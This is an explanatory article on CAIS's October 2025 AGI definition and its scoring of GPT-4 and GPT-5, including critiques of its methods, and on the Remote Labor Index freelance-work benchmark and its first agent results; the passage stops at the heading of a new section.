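# The Center for AI Safety in late 2025: "A Definition of AGI" and the Remote Labor Index

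## CAIS and its October 2025 definition of AGI

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies the risks of advanced AI and campaigns to reduce them. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded it in 2022 and directs it. Many people first heard of CAIS in May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed its one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

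Hendrycks is known among researchers largely for his tests of AI models. In 2020, while still at Berkeley, he and his colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that became a standard test for language models. Once the best models were answering about 90% of the questions correctly, CAIS and the data company Scale AI collected questions from specialists for a far harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in January 2025. Both are conventional benchmarks, with fixed sets of questions and known answers.

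A high score on either doesn't establish how close a model is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because people define the term differently. Some definitions compare a machine's mental abilities with a person's, while others are economic. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers in its charter to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI and its investor Microsoft have reportedly also used a cruder threshold, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The definition matters legally because, under an agreement the two companies updated in October 2025, Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Yet OpenAI left AGI off the five-level scale of AI progress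 it drew up in 2024, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that not all researchers accepted the company's definition.

### The definition and the theory behind it

On October 21, 2025, Hendrycks and 32 co-authors posted *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which gives a cognitive definition of AGI and a way to score systems against it. The paper defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." A system needs both versatility, meaning breadth, and proficiency, meaning depth. A chess program would not qualify because it has depth but no breadth.

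"A Definition of AGI" has an unusually mixed group of authors, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning; Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models; and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The most important author for the method is Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped build the theory of human intelligence it is based on.

That is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which came out of a statistical technique called factor analysis. Psychologists give a large group of people many short tests. People who do well on one tend to do well on the others, but some tests are more closely correlated than others. Vocabulary scores, for instance, correlate more strongly with general information than with the ability to rotate shapes mentally. The analyst looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce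 these correlations. In the simplest case, a person's standardized score on a test is *x* = *λf* + *e*, where *f* is the person's level on the factor, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and *e* is whatever is specific to that test, plus noise. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and nothing else in common, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analyst searches for the factors and loadings that best fit all the observed correlations at once.

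Raymond Cattell used such evidence to distinguish the ability to reason about new problems from accumulated knowledge. His student John Horn added further abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) summarizes the three levels of the combined Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory: a general factor at the top, a group of broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this structure. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the best-validated model of human intelligence, though they refer readers to psychologists who dispute it.

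"A Definition of AGI" gives each of the ten abilities it uses the same 10% weight, because Hendrycks and colleagues say they are agnostic about which abilities matter most in an AI. In people, skill at novel reasoning problems strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it more weight. That correlation need not hold for machines, since an AI might reason well and remember nothing.

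### How a model earns points

The AGI Score is the sum of the points for the ten abilities, and 100% means AGI. General knowledge merges two of CHC's broad abilities and speed draws on three, so the ten do not match CHC's one for one. The parts and their maximum points are as follows.

| Ability | Parts and maximum points |
|---|---|
| General knowledge (K) | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 |
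| Reading and writing (RW) | Letters and words 1, reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 |
| Mathematics (M) | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (R) | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 |
| Working memory (WM) | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, links between senses 2 |
| Long-term memory storage (MS) | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 |
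| Long-term memory retrieval (MR) | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 |
| Visual processing (V) | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 |
| Auditory processing (A) | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, phonetics 1, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 |
| Speed (S) | Ten simple tasks, 1 each |

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues sort these under four headings: acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. Because the weights are equal at the top level, some oddly matched skills at lower levels count the same. For example, planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are each worth one point.

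The rules for turning performance into points vary widely from part to part. Science is worth two points, one for each science in which a model shows proficiency, up to two. Proficiency in chemistry or biology requires a 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Physics requires a 5 on two AP exams. "A Definition of AGI" estimates that a 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher. Proficiency in a third science or in research-level chemistry adds no points, because the science score is meant to establish only appreciable knowledge.

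"A Definition of AGI" scores induction, the discovery of a rule from examples, by a model's percentile within a human population. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which figure is missing from a grid of abstract figures. The paper uses two private sets of these puzzles, each presented both as images and as verbal descriptions, and averages the model's percentile across the two sets. For each format, the model gets no points below the 50th percentile, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points from the 90th upward, for a maximum of four points across both formats.

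GPT-5, the OpenAI model of August 2025, got two of the four points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an article by one of the paper's authors and a journalist, suggests why it missed the others. It reports that models do worse than most people on Raven's puzzles shown as images, but that top models gain 15 to 40 points when given a text description of the same puzzles, and then beat most people. So GPT-5 presumably earned its points on the verbal version and missed the others more because of weak visual perception than weak reasoning.

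"A Definition of AGI" awards a model four points if its rate of hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, is under 5% on SimpleQA, and it describes no partial credit. SimpleQA is a collection of very specific factual questions from OpenAI, which the model answers without searching the internet. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions, according to Khoja and Hiscott, and got zero points.

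Rules of this kind make the score coarse. To get the two points for visual reasoning, for example, a model must be proficient at every skill on the list, and one requirement is a score above 80% on SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. On part of that test, Khoja and Hiscott give 43.8% for GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from May 2024), 70.8% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for the average person. GPT-5 had closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and the average person but still scored zero for visual reasoning. The AGI Score can therefore stay the same while a model improves, then jump when several results cross their thresholds together.

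The "well-educated adult" standard also varies somewhat between tasks. On the speed tasks, a model has to match the average performance of well-educated adults, and any time it spends "thinking" counts against it. To get full marks for induction, it has to place in the top tenth of the population.

### Tasks that people grade by hand

This makes the AGI Score a different kind of test from MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, give examples and sometimes name an existing dataset with a pass mark, but they say the definition is neither a dataset nor an automatic evaluation. Anyone can grade a model manually. A grader might show it the film *Wicked* and ask who took the credit for levitating Nessarose, or play the opening of "White Christmas" and ask for the next word. Some questions deliberately contain false premises, such as one about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign,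 which never took place. To test long-term memory storage, the grader has to return in a new session, often after the equivalent of two days or a week.

"A Definition of AGI" gives two reasons for not tying its definition to particular datasets. First, a dataset covers only part of the ability it tests, so the paper usually treats a good result on one as necessary but not sufficient. Second, AI companies sometimes train on material close to the test questions, and a grader can respond by rewording a question or writing a similar one. Graders can also adopt better tests as they appear without changing the definition.

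Two people who run the same model on MMLU should get nearly the same percentage, but they could reasonably publish different AGI Scores for it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this loss of repeatability and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgments are reasonable. That is harder with the Raven's puzzles, which outsiders cannot see. Keeping them private makes sense, since puzzles on the open internet soon end up in training data, but readers have to take four of the hundred points on trust.

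### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

"A Definition of AGI" grades two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode. All figures are percentage points, with a maximum of 10 per ability.

| Model | K | RW | M | R | WM | MS | MR | V | A | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 57 |

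GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. More than half of that comes from the first three columns, where it lost only one point, for culture. In reasoning it lost two points on induction and one on adaptation, a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. In working memory it got full marks for text, but only one point of four for vision, one of two for links between senses and none for sound. It got nothing for long-term storage. In retrieval it got four of the six points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations.

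In vision, GPT-5 earned half the points for perception, two of the three for generating images and video, and none for reasoning or scanning. It transcribed speech at human level, even with background noise, and lost one point for its voice, but failed the tests of phonetics, rhythm and musical judgment. The three points for speed are for reading, writing and arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues call this uneven profile "jagged."

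GPT-5's correct total is 57%, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave 58% in the first version of the paper because their summary table listed working memory at 5% instead of 4%. The detailed table in that version already added up to 4% (2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for vision and 1 for links between senses), so the 5% looks like a slip in adding or copying. GPT-5 did not do worse on a second attempt. The old figure had spread by the time it was corrected, and both the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* and Fourati give 58%.

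Hendrycks and colleagues also changed some of the wording in "A Definition of AGI". They first described general knowledge as what most members of society know or most adults have encountered. The corrected version refers to most well-educated people, which fits their definition of AGI better and sets a somewhat higher standard.

Of the 30 points between the two models, reasoning accounts for seven and mathematics for six. At least 12 come from sight and sound: six for auditory processing, four for visual processing and two for working memory beyond text. The authors graded GPT-4 as unable to see or hear. A good part of the rise from 27% to 57% therefore comes from OpenAI adding these senses to its models, which is progress toward this definition of AGI but little evidence that the models think better.

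Some of the 43 missing points are further away than others. Long-term storage accounts for ten of them, speed for seven, and working memory, retrieval and vision for six each. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except long-term storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja, speaking for himself and not his co-authors, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. The paper itself makes a much more modest forecast, that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

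### What the definition leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues limit the definition to mental abilities. They exclude motor skills and touch because testing these would measure the quality of a machine's sensors and moving parts, and their pointer test uses a virtual mouse so that a system needs no body. The standard is one educated person, so an AGI does not need the combined knowledge of all educated people.

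"A Definition of AGI" also excludes work from what it measures. It says that its score does not directly predict automation, and it leaves economic measurement to other projects. CAIS released one such project, the Remote Labor Index, nine days later. The paper's approach therefore differs from the $100 billion profit threshold, and it points out that the iPhone has earned billions though nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. This argument works against profit as a criterion but is weaker against the wording in OpenAI's charter, since an iPhone does not outperform people at most kinds of valuable work.

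"A Definition of AGI" distinguishes AGI from several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. Recursive AI can carry out the entire AI research and development cycle without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. According to the paper, it could lead to Superintelligence, which far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Replacement AI does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so human labor loses its economic value. The paper also defines three narrower types: an AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, one that can run sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, and one that can keep itself running indefinitely, acquiring resources and defending its existence.

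Under these definitions, a system that could automate AI research but couldn't keep a beat or tell which of two notes is higher would be Recursive AI but not AGI. A model could also score 100%, and so count as AGI, while most people kept their jobs, because it might cost more to run than a person's salary or lack a robot good enough to fix a pipe.

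## Objections to the definition and the authors' answers

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in a machine

Psychologists routinely assume that someone who does well on a test of an ability has that ability. The AGI Score relies on the same assumption about machines, and several critics think it fails there. Discussing "A Definition of AGI" on their podcast in December 2025, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued that anyone who uses a test made for people on something else has to establish again that it measures what its name suggests, which is called construct validity (Hanna and Bender, 2025). Bender joked that her few lines of Python were 1% AGI because they could do one of the working-memory tasks, which is to add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse the list.

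*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point more formally. A standardized procedure lets two testers reproduce each other's results, but it doesn't establish measurement invariance, which means that a given score indicates the same thing for people and machines. In the factor model *x* = *λf* + *e*, people and machines with the same level of the ability *f* would need to have the same expected score *x*. A person who does well on an art-history exam has usually read widely and remembered the material. A language model might do equally well because its training data contained the study guides, in which case its score would be a poor predictor of how it handles an unfamiliar question.

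Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They test many narrow abilities separately because a model can often get through a broad task by using a strong ability to make up for a missing one. They also use Raven's puzzles only to measure abstract induction, not as a strong indicator of an AI's overall intelligence. Under these rules, Bender's script would get at most one point and fail everything else. That is a good reason to have dozens of tests, but it doesn't establish that any particular point measures the ability it is labeled with. With only two graded models, nobody can check whether a model that passes the list task also does better at other things that need working memory.

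The list of abilities came from correlations between people's scores on intelligence tests. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that these correlations may not hold in non-human systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training, so the abilities of AI models are related to some degree. But the human pattern evidently doesn't carry over in detail, since GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, a combination hardly any person would have.

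The AGI Score is also not what psychologists mean by general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that psychometrics already has a definition of general intelligence, which AI researchers have mostly ignored. In CHC theory, general intelligence is the factor at the top of the hierarchy, which analysts estimate from correlations between test scores, while the AGI Score is a sum with equal weights. The evidence for CHC supports the list of abilities in people much better than it supports the sum.

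The list of abilities also involved some choices. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in a review by McGrew, including smell, touch and movement. A definition of mental ability can reasonably omit those three, but why it gives speed as much weight as reasoning is less clear. Bender imagined a system of rocks and tides that did everything an AGI should, but on a geological timescale, and asked why its slowness would disqualify it. One could reply that an adult who needed a year to answer a simple question wouldn't be proficient, but that hardly justifies giving speed ten points. Without speed, GPT-5 would have 54 points out of 90, or 60%.

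Hanna and Bender also complain that the history questions follow the American exam system, with separate categories for Europe, the United States and the world. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. More fundamentally, Hanna and Bender object that ranking minds on a single scale is a eugenic project, citing critics who linked Cattell's writings to eugenics. This objection applies to the total score and the tradition behind it, and has little bearing on whether GPT-5 can remember a conversation.

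The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She says abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners, and she expects similar limits in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues can accept much of this, since their definition requires a set of abilities, not a single faculty behind them. But if Gopnik is right that abilities conflict, improving one may lower a system's score on another.

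### Memory and "capability contortions"

GPT-5's biggest gap is the ten points for long-term memory storage. To test this ability, a grader might introduce the model to several fictional people, teach it an invented cipher or tell it always to use the Oxford comma. After a delay, the grader checks what the model remembers, with external tools such as internet search turned off. For a set of 10 to 20 words, the model must recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be correct.

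The language models of 2025 didn't learn from use in this way, because their weights stayed fixed after training. Developers mainly worked around this by putting large amounts of material into the context window, the text a model can take in at once, or by having software search a collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions," in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. They object that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to tasks that accumulate weeks of material. They argue that search hides both a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of lasting memory of its own experience. They suggest that a real memory might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

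A workaround that succeeds may deserve some credit. People keep notebooks and calendars, and Bender argued that letting people consult sources during a test doesn't necessarily mask anything about their thinking. The paper's own practice also varies. It allows search for questions about current affairs, and GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that lets it write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Those chains could also count as a contortion, because the model may be using its skill at producing text to make up for weak reasoning in a single step. Hendrycks and colleagues give no general rule for telling a legitimate method from a contortion.

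The ban on search makes sense for SimpleQA, because the score would no longer measure what a model knew if it could look up the answers. For storage, delayed tests could mostly replace a ban. If long contexts break down after weeks of material, a model that relies on them will fail a test given at that point. A grader could allow any memory the system keeps for itself and set limits on time and cost. Counting workarounds would give GPT-5 at most all ten storage points and the four for avoiding hallucinations, for a total of 71%. The real gain would be smaller, since some of the tests require a model to recognize faces and voices it encountered two days earlier, and written notes would be of little use.

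*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes a related ambiguity about initiative, since the definition doesn't state whether a model can rely on being prompted. In the memory tests, this depends on the task. The model has to use the Oxford comma without a reminder, but it can wait to be asked about the botanist's hobby.

### Adding up the abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Their method of adding up the ten scores is inconsistent with that comparison, because it lets strength in one ability fully make up for weakness in another. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is 0 because it scores 0 on long-term storage. Without that score, the arithmetic mean is 63% and the geometric mean is 58%. The choice of formula therefore makes little difference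 for the other nine abilities. The dispute is almost entirely about how much a single zero should count.

Fourati, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, proposed a compromise in October 2025. He uses a family of averages,

M(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. The lower *p* is, the more the weakest abilities count. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, where the ordinary averages he started from were 27% and 58%.

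Zeros are a problem for this method too. A single zero makes M(*p*) zero for every *p* at or below 0, so Fourati replaces each zero with what is in effect a millionth of full marks. Without this replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 instead of the 16% he reports, and with a number a thousand times smaller it would be 8%. The 24% figure is less sensitive to the replacement and would drop only to about 22% with true zeros.

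Fourati argues that his figure is more realistic than 58% because versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar visual puzzles. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. He also applies geometric means within each ability, which produces odd results. GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%, mostly because it failed the card-sorting task, which is worth one point out of ten.

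In his most useful exercise, he imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term storage and is otherwise the same. On the corrected scores, this change would add three points to the AGI Score but raise the geometric mean from 0 to 54%. Someone who wants to know how many abilities a model has would consider the improvement small, but it might be the most important one on the list for someone who wants an assistant that can work on a project for a month.

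Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the objection. They say that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% for storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. Fourati's measure, with true zeros, would give the same system about 36%. They call the total a convenience that could mislead and recommend reporting the whole cognitive profile. That is good advice, but their abstract gives the totals, and people repeat a single percentage. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind had suggested another way to avoid this problem. Their "Levels of AGI," which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* discusses, keeps depth of performance separate from breadth.

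### Weak questions and the missing human score

A model could answer some of the sample questions in "A Definition of AGI" without watching the films they are about. It could identify who took credit for levitating Nessarose in *Wicked* from a plot summary, and guess whether a dwarf in *Avengers: Infinity War* is taller than Rocket Raccoon from the usual size of raccoons. The *Star Wars* question, about the midi-chlorian count Ben Kenobi gives for Darth Vader, is better because the film never mentions one, so a model that invents a number fails.

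Rewording the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, doesn't help if the model already knows the film's plot. Graders would need a film that nobody has written about. As a similar precaution, one of the paper's memory tests uses a new short story. Only two points depend on films, one for answering questions about a long video and one for recalling a movie two days later, so the problem has little effect on the total score.

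The Advanced Placement exams matter more, because they can supply up to six of the ten points for general knowledge. Hanna was not surprised that models do well on them, because many study guides are online. *On the universal definition of intelligence* adds that training datasets are now so large that it is very hard to tell how much they overlap with a test. It also reports a worry that developers seeking a high score will train on each subtest separately instead of improving general ability.

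The paper answers this objection by counting a top grade only if the model also passes checks for memorization and robustness. But Hendrycks and colleagues publish GPT-5's points for these subjects without the exam results or the checks behind them, so readers can't tell how strict the checks were. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the definition, has since warned against reading too much into test results in general. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who believe AGI is already here confuse benchmark performance, which is often easy to game, with flexibility in the real world.

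The paper also gives no total score for any human. It reports human results for some individual tests, such as 86% on a set of logic questions, but its summary gives scores only for two models. A typical graduate would almost certainly fall short of 100%, because full marks for induction require placing in the top tenth of the comparison population. Three more points are for generating images and short videos, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to depict anything complicated.

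The authors say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas, not simply someone with a degree. That standard is considerably higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hanna and Bender asked what the score was a percentage of, and literally it is a percentage of the available points. Without total scores for people, nobody knows whether GPT-5's 57% is far below an ordinary graduate's result or fairly close to it, but giving the tests to a few hundred graduates would settle this.

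### Khoja's forecast

Khoja's forecast of a 50% chance that a model will pass 95% by the end of 2028 depends heavily on memory. Long-term memory storage is worth 10% of the score, so even a model that is perfect at everything else needs more than half of the storage points to pass 95%.

Khoja and Hiscott doubt that solving long-term storage will take a "paradigm shift" like the pretrained Transformer, the basis of today's language models. Their main evidence is that the leading companies are working on it and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that promising ideas are close to existing ones. An executive's optimism about his own industry's research is weak evidence, and Khoja and Hiscott call long-term storage the most uncertain of the gaps.

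Khoja and Hiscott have better evidence for some of the others. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, although the paper requires over 90% on a version of it. They think GPT-5's remaining trouble with reasoning comes mainly from poor visual perception, partly because an engineer found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when he enlarged them without changing the logic. Anthropic's Claude models already hallucinated far less than OpenAI's. In audio, the voice models of a startup, Sesame AI, were ahead of those from the largest companies, which suggests that the large companies had other priorities. Their evidence is weakest for intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible, while the paper's pass mark is 85%. Khoja and Hiscott had no trend to extend and relied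 on the general tendency of models to improve.

In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja wrote that the newest models had made him more confident in the forecast, and he left the probabilities unchanged. Published AGI Scores can't yet confirm or refute the forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and in November 2026 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* was still using their 2025 figures. Hendrycks and colleagues had also predicted that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, and that year has passed without an official result to compare with their prediction.

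## The Remote Labor Index and its first results

CAIS and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) on October 30, 2025, to measure how much paid work AI can do. It consists of 240 freelance projects that human professionals have already completed. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a command line or a desktop to carry out a task in many steps, gets a client's instructions and files. People then judge whether the client would accept its work. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, earlier benchmarks tested intelligence or isolated skills such as coding and basic web browsing, so they didn't show how AI would affect the economy.

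### One project from start to finish

In one project, a client wanted five short 3D animations to advertise a new pair of earbuds. The brief said to show the silicone tips, a stem that swaps out to replace the battery, the charging case, and the left and right marks. The client supplied five pictures. Three show the earbuds from the back, front and top, one shows how the battery comes out, and one shows the case. The freelancer had to deliver five video clips and the 3D models of the earbuds and case.

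Every project has a written brief, a folder of input files and a folder with the freelancer's finished work. That work is the reference deliverable, and people judge the AI's version against it. The Center for AI Safety's *The RLI public set* (2025) shows this structure in ten sample projects.

No agent did the earbuds project acceptably, according to The Washington Post (2026). GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made poor 3D models. Manus, an agent from a Chinese company of the same name, made no 3D model at all, and its earbuds looked different from one clip to the next.

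### Where the projects came from

According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), the research team collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The team checked the projects for completeness and quality and kept 240. These come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, architecture, game development, audio production, data analysis and translation. The team bought most of the work from the people who made it, replaced company names and logos with invented ones, and blurred clients' faces.

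The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were much higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because of a few very large projects. The longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. Together the projects were worth $143,991, although this leaves out the 5% with no known price. The freelancers reported the figures themselves, and some estimated a fair price for redoing the work instead of reporting what a client had paid.

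CAIS and Scale AI keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train models on them. They published the other ten, along with the software that evaluators use to view the work.

The team left out many kinds of remote work:

- work that needs contact with the client, such as tutoring and customer service
- work that needs a team, such as project management
- work with results that take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results
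- testing of clients' live websites, and collecting data from sites that forbid bots
- most legal work, because the files contain personal information
- desktop applications, which evaluators couldn't open in their web-based viewer
- content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of these projects

The last exclusion makes sense for a test of progress, since projects that every agent can do are of little use for comparing agents. But because of it, an RLI score doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that AI can do. Leaving out writing lowers the scores, while leaving out teamwork and contact with clients probably raises them.

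### How people judge the work

Human evaluators do all the judging, because no automatic grader could reliably assess such a mixture of drawings, videos, sound files and 3D models. An evaluator reads the brief, looks at the reference deliverable, and then opens the AI's work and gives it one of three ratings:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the reference deliverable or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
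2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the reference deliverable.

The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep evaluators' personal tastes out of the decision. If the professional's work has a small flaw, evaluators must forgive the same flaw in the AI's. The scale has no rating for work that is somewhat worse than the professional's but still good enough to pay for, so evaluators must use their own judgment in those cases.

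The final rating is the majority vote of three evaluators, who spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each evaluation at launch. They could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost everything failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each passed a random 3% of the deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

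The team's own checks are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had passed, so few of the successes are likely to be mistakes. Two of them also looked at AI deliverables from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. This implies, with 95% confidence, that evaluators wrongly failed at most 5.8% of deliverables. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the best agent scored only 2.5%, so wrongly failing even 3% of its deliverables would hide more than half of its successes.

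### Four ways to keep score

The main measure is the automation rate, the percentage of projects on which the AI's work gets a 2 or a 3. It gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough, so the RLI also has an Elo score, named after the rating system used in chess. Evaluators look at two agents' work on the same project and decide which is closer to something a client would accept. If both are acceptable, they choose the one of higher quality. These choices, together with the comparisons between AI and human work, determine the ratings. For agents with ratings *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that evaluators prefer the first agent's work is

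*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. The human professionals have a fixed rating of 1,000.

Dollars earned is the total price that the human professionals put on the projects an agent completes successfully. Autoflation is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of getting all the projects done, if clients use the cheapest acceptable method for each one:

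autoflation = 1 − [min(*h*₁, *a*₁) + … + min(*h*ₙ, *a*ₙ)] / (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ).

Here *h* is the human price of a project and *a* is the lowest cost at which any AI has done it acceptably. If no AI has, the human price stands. The prices in this example are invented:

| Invented project | Human price | Cheapest acceptable AI work | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $2 | $2 |
| Sound clip | $20 | $25 | $20 |
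| House plans | $1,880 | None | $1,880 |
| Total | $2,000 | | $1,902 |

Autoflation is 1 − 1,902/2,000, or 4.9%. The sound clip adds nothing to it because the human was cheaper. If one agent did both the logo and the sound clip, its automation rate would be 67% and it would have earned $120. On its leaderboard page, Scale AI also defines cost savings as the average of the percentages saved on each project. In this example it would be 33%, because the $100 logo counts as much as the $1,880 house plans.

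### The October 2025 results

The six agents all scored close to zero. The number of projects in this table is the automation rate multiplied by 240.

| Agent | Developer | Automation rate | Projects | Elo score | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2.1% | 5 | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.1% | 5 | 441 | $1,280 |
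| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.7% | 4 | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 1.3% | 3 | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 |

Scale AI says it uses the 230 private projects for scoring, but the published rates correspond to whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240. The leaderboard showed "±0.00" after each rate, with a note that the automation rate has no confidence interval.

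That is a reasonable summary of these particular projects, but it makes the ranking look firmer than it is. Manus succeeded on only one more project than Grok 4 or Sonnet 4.5, and four more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, Manus's six successes in 240 would be compatible with a long-run success rate of about 1% to 5%, and Gemini's two with a rate of about 0.2% to 3%. The results are good evidence that all six agents failed at nearly every project, but they don't reliably show which agent was best.

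Earnings are even more sensitive to single projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the total, since most of the projects it completed paid little. One success on the $22,500 project would have earned an agent 13 times what Manus made. Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025) gives the same earnings as the table for Manus, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, while Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* gives $1,810 as the most that any agent earned. Autoflation was also low, since the agents' combined successes would have been worth less than 5% of the total even if no two agents had succeeded on the same project.

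Manus's 98-point Elo lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro implies that evaluators would prefer its work about 64% of the time. Its rating also implies that it would win about one in 18 comparisons against the human professionals, but it matched or beat them on only one project in 40. A single rating can't fit all the comparisons exactly, so the gap between an agent's rating and the professionals' 1,000 is only a rough guide to how far its work is from professional quality.

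CAIS and Scale AI saw signs of steady progress in the Elo scores, and Scale AI writes that newer models "consistently rank higher than older ones," but these six scores only weakly support that. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was the newest model but came fourth. Manus came first with work it had mostly produced in June, before OpenAI released GPT-5.

### The conditions of the test

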